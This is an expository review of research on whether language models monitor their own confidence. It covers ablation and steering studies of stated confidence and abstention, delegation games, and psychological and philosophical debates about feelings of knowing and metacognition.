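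It is disputed whether backups really switch on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are counterweights, components that oppose a signal all the time and stop opposing it when the signal disappears. They had four models judge statements true or false, varied the dose on the one or two neurons that mattered most, and measured the contributions of other components. Within the natural range, these contributions followed a straight line:

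contribution = a + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

The two accounts are more similar than they appear. If a = 2 and γ = −2, a component contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 2 when the signal is fully ablated (λ = 0). It looks dormant in the intact model, although it responds to the signal in the same way throughout. A single full ablation cannot distinguish it from a component that switches on at a threshold, but a series of partial ablations can. On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that the model does not use the signal.

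### Both tests on stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, applied both tests to Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings of its own earlier answers to trivia questions. They focused on the line break right after the answer, which the model processes before it reads the request for a rating.

Steering at the line break moved the ratings up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect. A separate test of sufficiency replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced confidence to the lowest class, and then restored the original activation at a single position. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring it at the next token recovered none.

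To test necessity, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This only partly disrupted the ratings. The model may rely only a little on the line break, or it may have other routes. A further experiment in the same study supports the second explanation. The researchers stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the line break. With a long prompt, which put more than a hundred tokens between the two, this had no effect beyond the control. With a very short prompt, it changed about 21% of the ratings, against about 10% for the control. When they stopped every later token in the long prompt from attending to the line break, 20% of the ratings changed, so the information had evidently been travelling through the tokens in between.

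The results for Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, are a clear case of sufficiency without apparent necessity. Restoring the activation at the line break recovered much of the lost confidence, but mean ablation there had no more effect than ablation at the next token. Probes decoded confidence about as well from the last token of the written reasoning as from the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the reasoning provides a redundant copy. This is plausible, but the probe results do not show that the model uses that copy. Ablating the line break and the end of the reasoning together would test the explanation directly.

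These ablations show that a position matters, but not that confidence does, because averaging over trials erases everything that distinguishes one question and answer from another, including difficulty and familiarity. The researchers tried to address this problem by copying the line-break activation from one trial into another. High-confidence activations raised the ratings of low-confidence trials, low-confidence activations lowered the ratings of high-confidence trials, and copies between trials with similar confidence had much less effect. The researchers conclude that the position carries confidence and not merely content that correlates with it. The swap does rule out disruption from unrelated content, but their conclusion is too strong because the copied activation also carries difficulty and anything else that varies with confidence.

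*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) extended the restoration method to error detection. When the answer was corrupted, restoring the activation after it recovered the model's ability to detect its errors, which again supports sufficiency. The restored activation could carry the result of a self-assessment, or a trace of the answer and its evidence that later layers use to make the assessment themselves.

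### The link between abstention and correctness

Most of these results concern how much a behaviour changes. If the model uses a direction to monitor its own accuracy, ablating that direction should make abstention less predictive of whether the model's answer would have been right, while leaving forced-answer accuracy unchanged. The abstention rate itself could rise, fall or stay the same.

Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it had to answer them all. To measure how well abstention separates its right answers from its wrong ones, let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p below it. Then

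d′ = z(abstention rate when the forced answer is wrong) − z(abstention rate when it is right)

| Result of ablation | Abstains when right | Abstains when wrong | Overall abstention | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 60% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Lower rate, same link | 10% | 43% | 23% | 1.1 |
| Same rate, no link | 36% | 36% | 36% | 0 |

A researcher who recorded only the overall rate would find a large effect in the second row and none in the third. The third row is the result we would expect from monitoring if the model has no other way to assess its answers. But if a direction carried only an unrelated tendency to abstain, removing its variation would leave the link unchanged or strengthen it.

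Mean ablation might push abstention close to 0% or 100%, where the link is hard to measure. To avoid this, researchers could set the value along d to several constants and compare d′ at each. Alternatively, they could use resample ablation, which gives each trial the value from another randomly chosen trial. This keeps the spread of values the same but makes each value unrelated to the trial's question.

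The experiment also needs to control for the size of the change. Removing a random direction is a weak control because an activation usually has very little along it. If the component along the confidence direction is 20% of the activation's length in a space of 5,000 dimensions, removing it shifts the activation about 14 times as far as removing a typical random direction. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses the same problem in a vision model, using control changes that match the ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the ablated part computed. An equivalent control for a confidence direction would move each activation along an arbitrary direction by the same distance as the ablation does.

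In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found that correctness did not predict abstention once their statistical model included the measures of confidence. If a direction captured all of that confidence, ablating it should remove most of the link between correctness and abstention. But activations from a phase without an abstain option still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both log-probability and verbal confidence. Both measures may miss much of what determines abstention, so the abstention rate could barely change even if ablation removed the link.

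Passing this test does not establish monitoring, because a direction can be necessary and sufficient even if it encodes only question difficulty. A model that abstains on questions that look hard will abstain more often on those it would get wrong. Holding its difficulty estimate constant would weaken the correlation between abstention and error, but would not change forced-answer accuracy if the model does not use that estimate to choose an answer. A direction that encodes only familiarity would produce the same pattern.

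A stricter version of the test measures the link within a single question. Researchers could present each question with its real options in several orders and keep the questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. General difficulty and familiarity with the entity do not change with the order, so they cannot explain why the model abstains more often in the orders where it would be wrong. If ablation removes that pattern, the direction carries information about the particular attempt. That information could still be the strength of evidence for the leading answer, which also varies with the order.

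### When accuracy and confidence fall together

The requirement that accuracy stay intact may be hard to meet. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same parts of a model produce its answers and its uncertainty. They had each of eight models answer every question 32 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's activations. Next they zeroed the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time and recorded the model's accuracy and the probe's prediction.

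Layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe's output. The size of the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, with a median R² of 0.33. To account for redundancy between layers, the researchers also removed random sets of layers, each layer with a probability of 20%, and used regression to estimate each layer's contribution. The contributions to accuracy and to the probe's output correlated more than expected by chance in all but one combination.

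They also used causal tracing, a restoration method like the one in the study of stated confidence. They blanked out the name in a question and restored one activation at a time. In most cases, the recovery of the probe's prediction explained over 60% of the variation in the recovery of the right answer. One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the token "Google" made the right answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

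Teplica and colleagues interpret the overlap as "uncertainty introspection" on the process of answering. The overlap fits a first-order account at least as well, since ablation that lowers accuracy should lower both a monitor's estimate and the strength of the evidence. However, the probe's predictions stayed roughly calibrated after ablation more often than chance would explain.

Zeroing whole layers is also too coarse to show whether two signals are the same. A layer performs many functions, so two signals can share every layer and still lie along different directions. Zeroing an early or late feed-forward layer can leave a model unable to write coherent text, as the researchers acknowledge. A fall in the probe's output also does not show whether the model would abstain.

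### Self-correction under steering

One recent experiment did separate a monitoring-like behaviour from the quality of the first response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B for simple explanations while steering it towards an unrelated topic. When it was asked how to calculate a probability and steered towards body positions, the model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time mostly on the subject. Models made no such restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

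The researchers looked for sparse-autoencoder latents that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question or belongs to another one. They found 26 and set them to zero during steering. As a control, they did the same with random latents matched for how often and how strongly they were active.

| Measure | Steering only | 26 latents removed | Random latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
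| Responses with a restart | 7.4% | 5.5% | – |
| Responses with a successful restart | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| First-attempt score out of 100 | 26.3 | 27.4 | – |

Removing the latents made restarts rarer without lowering the score of the first attempt, and removing random latents did not have this effect. Restarts also fell by 30% to 45% on 20 new prompts about other subjects, so the effect did not depend on the prompts used to find the latents. About three-quarters of the restarts remained in the main experiment, so the latents are at most one contributor, unless self-repair hid part of their effect.

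A further control weakens the case for internal monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic text from steered responses and had an unsteered model continue it. This model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for a matched steered model. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and a model can restart without detecting anything unusual in its activations. The latents also do not look like a clean error detector, because some are more active when the text is off topic and others when it is on topic, and removing either group reduced successful restarts. The researchers therefore do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

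The first-attempt score is a weaker control than it seems, because the researchers had tuned the steering to bring that score down to about 30, and a response that is already off topic can't get much worse. Scoring unsteered answers with the same latents removed would be a better test for damage.

The published figures also show a change in how often the model restarts. About half of all restarts improved the response both before and after the ablation, which suggests that the remaining restarts worked as well as before. The experiment would show that the latents help the model recognise its errors only if ablating them made restarts depend less on how far the first attempt had strayed.

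## When a first-order cue counts as part of self-monitoring

Suppose a researcher matches trials on difficulty, familiarity and the strength of evidence for each answer, and the confidence effect disappears. The model may still monitor itself. People also judge what they know from cues like these, so the controls may have removed the information that confidence is based on.

### Feelings of knowing and their cues

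Someone who cannot recall the name of the principality between France and Spain may still feel sure they know it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and it predicts better than chance whether the person will later recognise the answer (Andorra). According to an older account, an internal monitor directly detects whether the answer is in memory, much as a computer can list the files on a disk without opening them.

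*How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) argues that the feeling of knowing comes from the search for an answer, not from a separate monitor. The search brings to mind fragments of the word, related facts and associations. The more of these that come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling, so a search that brings up wrong information also makes the feeling misleading. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, the feeling was stronger for questions that brought answers to mind more readily, whether or not people could later recognise the right one. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) adds that the familiarity of the question affects the feeling early on, and that what comes to mind affects it later if the question is familiar enough.

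The objection to strict controls then runs as follows:

1. A person's feeling of knowing is a case of self-monitoring.
2. People infer the feeling from the familiarity of the question and from what comes to mind as they search.
3. Matching trials on familiarity and strength of evidence holds these cues constant.

Therefore, a model that monitored itself as people do would seem not to monitor itself at all.

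If confidence is the sum of familiarity and ease of retrieval, and the two are independent with equal variance, then matching trials on familiarity removes half the variance in confidence. Matching on both cues removes all of it, so the matched trials can't reveal an effect of confidence even if confidence alone determines whether the system answers.

The best reply to this objection is that the two cues differ in origin. A name's fame is much the same for everyone, while ease of retrieval is a by-product of this system's own attempt at the question. Matching on fame and general difficulty leaves such by-products intact, as does presenting one question with its options in several orders. The objection therefore holds only against matching on the strength of evidence itself, which may remove confidence altogether and so makes a null result uninformative.

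### Opting out without representing one's own state

The objection also assumes that a feeling inferred from cues is self-monitoring, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers disputes. His main target is research on monkeys. In a typical experiment, a macaque judges whether a pattern is dense or sparse. A correct choice earns a reward, a wrong one brings a time-out, and a third symbol skips to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the patterns get harder to tell apart, and some psychologists conclude that they are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers (2004), in *Monitoring without metacognition*, proposed that the animals are thinking, but only about the world. His argument has three premises:

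1. A process is metacognitive only if it represents another mental process. Monitoring or controlling that process is not enough.
2. To skip at the right times, an animal needs only a weak belief about the pattern and an expectation that neither answer is likely to pay off.
3. The belief is about the pattern and the expectation is about the result of an action, so neither represents the animal's own state.

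Therefore, skipping at the right times is not evidence of metacognition.

Carruthers's *Two Concepts of Metacognition* applies the same analysis to memory. A monkey can follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever image comes to mind, without representing that image as a memory.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, cite two findings in support. Capuchin monkeys made no sensible use of the skip symbol when there were two possible answers, but did when there were six. If a reward is worth 1, a time-out costs k and skipping is worth 0, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving when

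p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0.5, the threshold is one third. The chance that a blind guess is right is above that threshold with two answers and below it with six, so sensitivity to risk explains the capuchins' behaviour. But this does not favour Carruthers's reading, because an animal aware of its uncertainty would face the same payoffs.

The other, more informative finding comes from autistic and non-autistic adults who did a skipping task modelled on the monkeys' and a task in which they rated their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and the autistic participants were worse at rating their confidence but no worse at skipping. Carruthers and Williams infer that skipping requires no metacognition, although they concede that it could draw on a separate metacognitive capacity. Unreliable measurement in either task would also produce a near-zero correlation.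 Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a language model's abstentions and its stated confidence measure the same ability.

Carruthers's critics mostly reject his requirement that metacognition represent what it evaluates. Proust (2019) suggests that the prefix in "metacognition" tempts people to read the term as second-order. Spatan (2024), in *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, describes Proust's alternative, procedural metacognition, in which one part of a cognitive system evaluates another without representing it. The evaluation relies on cues such as ease of processing. In one experiment that Spatan cites, people were more likely to believe statements like "Lima is in Peru" when the colour of the text made it easy to read. Legibility is not evidence of where Lima is, so the readers seem to have relied on how easily they processed the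 text. Carruthers could answer that legibility merely strengthens the belief that Lima is in Peru.

Spatan also argues that people's feelings of certainty vary when their probability estimates do not. Carruthers can partly accommodate this, since he allows the probability needed for an action to rise with the stakes. Both camps accept that familiarity and ease of processing drive these feelings. They disagree largely over whether evaluation without representation should be called metacognition, which no experiment on monkeys or models will settle.

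### Three criteria and three imagined systems

Asking which properties a signal has is more useful than asking whether it counts as part of self-monitoring. One candidate is model-specific information, where the signal predicts this model's success better than an outside observer of the question could. Another is general use, where the same signal serves several decisions, such as abstaining, seeking help, revising an answer and reporting confidence. The most demanding is self-attribution, which requires the signal to represent the state as the system's own.

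Three simple systems show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. A thresholder answers when its highest output probability is above 0.6. A name detector answers when the name in the question activates a familiarity feature. An error tracker has learned from thousands of marked answers how often it fails in each subject, and answers when its expected error rate is below 40%.

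| System | Model-specific information | General use | Self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholder | Yes | Only if other decisions use the same probability | No |
| Name detector | A little | Possible | No |
| Error tracker | None beyond an observer who has the same record | Possible | Only if it separates its own errors from others' |

Whether a signal counts as model-specific depends on what information and computation the observer is allowed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require the reported quantity to share much information with the model's hidden states and little with the input. If taken literally, this condition can't be met in any ordinary run, because the model computes its hidden states from the input, so they can't contain more information about anything than the input does. Only an outside intervention, such as an added vector, avoids this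 problem. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, offer a workable version that limits the observer's resources. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a patient who learns of a fever from a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it just as reliably.

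The thresholder passes the test if the observer sees only the question, because the probability it uses depends on its own weights. It fails if the observer can also query the model and read that probability. The name detector has a small advantage over an observer who looks up how famous the name is, because the name's prominence in the training text will not exactly match its general fame.

An outsider with the same marked answers could make the same predictions as the error tracker, roughly as Seo and colleagues' question-only classifier did for LLaMA. The error tracker's signal may therefore contain nothing private, even though it most plainly concerns the system's own performance. The thresholder's signal is private but is only about the answers. Singh and colleagues treat private information as necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense of inner monitoring. The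 error tracker suggests that private information is not necessary for self-monitoring by inference, a weaker notion that they set aside.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for model-specific information in the stated confidence of 20 models. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no, and examined pairs of models that disagreed. If stated confidence contains such information, the model that answered yes should do better. On a set of factual questions, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037, and it vanished among pairs with similar overall accuracy. In six of seven further comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's correctness better than its own repeated judgements did. These comparisons slightly favor the average,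 because averaging cancels errors peculiar to each model.

One set of mathematics problems was an exception, showing a correlation of 0.072 that persisted among pairs of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting trace this correlation to reasoning models that began solving the problem when asked whether they could. They discount it because they define metacognition as assessing an ability without exercising it. But on Koriat's account, people asked only for a feeling of knowing normally search for the answer and observe the outcome, so the definition would also exclude much of human self-monitoring.

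A signal can inform many decisions and still be about the world rather than the model, just as a weather forecast helps a person decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive or cancel a picnic. Gemma 2's unknown-entity latent affected both refusals and the model's claims to know an entity, so a name detector can influence at least two decisions. Conversely, an error tracker connected only to the abstain option would fail the general-use criterion, even though it records the model's own mistakes.

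Self-attribution matters once another agent is involved. A system working alone can use an entry reading "chess: 70% wrong" even though the entry doesn't specify whose errors it counts. If the system has a teammate who gets 40% of chess questions wrong, it needs two entries and must record which one is its own.

A related test asks models to distinguish a change in their own activations from a change in their input. Earlier studies added a concept vector to a model's activations and asked whether it detected the change. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. The models had to choose between altered text, altered activations and no change. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B mostly chose "no change" and did not distinguish the two kinds of interference either. These results are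 evidence against self-attribution in these models, although a model might represent the difference internally and fail to report it.

### Delegation in place of self-report

Language models are trained on a lot of human writing about doubt and confidence, so they can produce convincing statements of uncertainty without examining anything in themselves. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows from animal research to avoid relying on such statements. In its Delegate Game, the model is never asked how confident it is. It sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, to maximise the team's score. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions, with the model's own answers unmarked and the teammate's marked right or wrong.

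Ackerman ran the game on 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. The game used 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Every model had answered all the questions beforehand. A model that used its own confidence should have delegated the questions it had got wrong, or those on which its output entropy had been high.

Hard-looking questions could produce the same pattern, so Ackerman controlled for several surface cues: the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, depending on the question set, human-rated difficulty or answer type. For models whose token probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

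A small effect remained after these controls. The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed a reliable effect on all four question sets. When output entropy replaced correctness, the correlation was close to 0.5 in the best model. Squaring these correlations shows that correctness accounted for at most 9% of the remaining variation in delegation, and entropy for about 25% in the best model. Newer models tended to do better, so current ones may well exceed these values.

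Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty. Nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team ever outscored its better member, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

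The remaining correlation could overstate model-specific information, because a short list of cues misses much of what a classifier trained on the whole question would find. It could also understate that information, because a model's estimate of what other people know may depend partly on how easily the model produces the answer. Controlling for that estimate then removes some of the model's own confidence, which is the danger that Koriat's account raises.

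Ackerman handled the output confound better. In the main game, the possible answers compete with the delegation token, so a strong answer could suppress delegation mechanically. In another version, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The correlation between delegation and entropy shrank but generally survived in the models he tested. In most cases, delegation also followed entropy more closely than the models' stated confidence did, and followed surface cues less closely. These results suggest that the decision whether to delegate draws on something related to the strength of the evidence, which is also available to the thresholder.

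A companion task, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question again, learns that its earlier answer was wrong without being shown it, and must choose a different one. In a neutral version, the prompt says only that the response was lost. The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.5, which is about the best any model achieved. Three OpenAI models changed their answers in ways that random choice, picking implausible options, or added noise could not explain. They tended to switch to their original second choice.

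Ackerman takes this as evidence of self-modelling, but a simpler mechanism would also fit. If the message "your answer was incorrect" lowers the score of the leading option, the runner-up will often win, especially when the two were close. Ackerman did find that models changed their answers more when they had been less certain. The models that did well at this game were not the ones that did well at delegation. This doesn't support the idea that both rely on a single confidence signal, though performance in each game also depends on other things.

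### Which criteria an intervention can test

Steering cannot show that a signal carries model-specific information. That depends on how the signal varies with success in ordinary runs, and steering replaces its ordinary value with one the experimenter chose. Singh and colleagues make the same point about introspection, arguing that an effect on behaviour shows that a representation has a causal role, but not that the model has privileged access to it. The comparison with an outside observer has to come from unsteered trials. Ablation can then show whether the decision depends on the private part of the signal, as in the test that reorders a question's options.

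General use is the criterion best suited to testing by intervention. A researcher can steer along one direction and measure abstention, delegation, revision and stated confidence, using different answer formats for each. Steering towards low confidence should increase abstention, delegation and revision, and lower stated confidence. A vector that only favours the token "5" would not produce this pattern, but one that weakens the evidence for every answer could. So could one that creates a general unwillingness to commit, like the signal Kumaran found in Gemma 4.

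An experiment can test self-attribution only indirectly, through one of its consequences. Ackerman's materials already include suitable questions about how confident the model is that it would answer correctly and what percentage of college-educated people would. If steering towards low confidence lowers both estimates equally, the vector probably represents difficulty for anyone. If it lowers only the model's estimate for itself, general difficulty is a poor explanation. However, both estimates could also fall equally if the vector concerned only the model itself but the model based its estimate for people on its estimate for itself.

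Even if the two estimates were separate, that would not meet Carruthers's requirement. A system could keep one number that affects only its own decisions and another that affects only its predictions about people, without representing whose accuracy either number measures. Steering the first number would change only the self-estimate, just as it would in a system that represented that number as its own accuracy.
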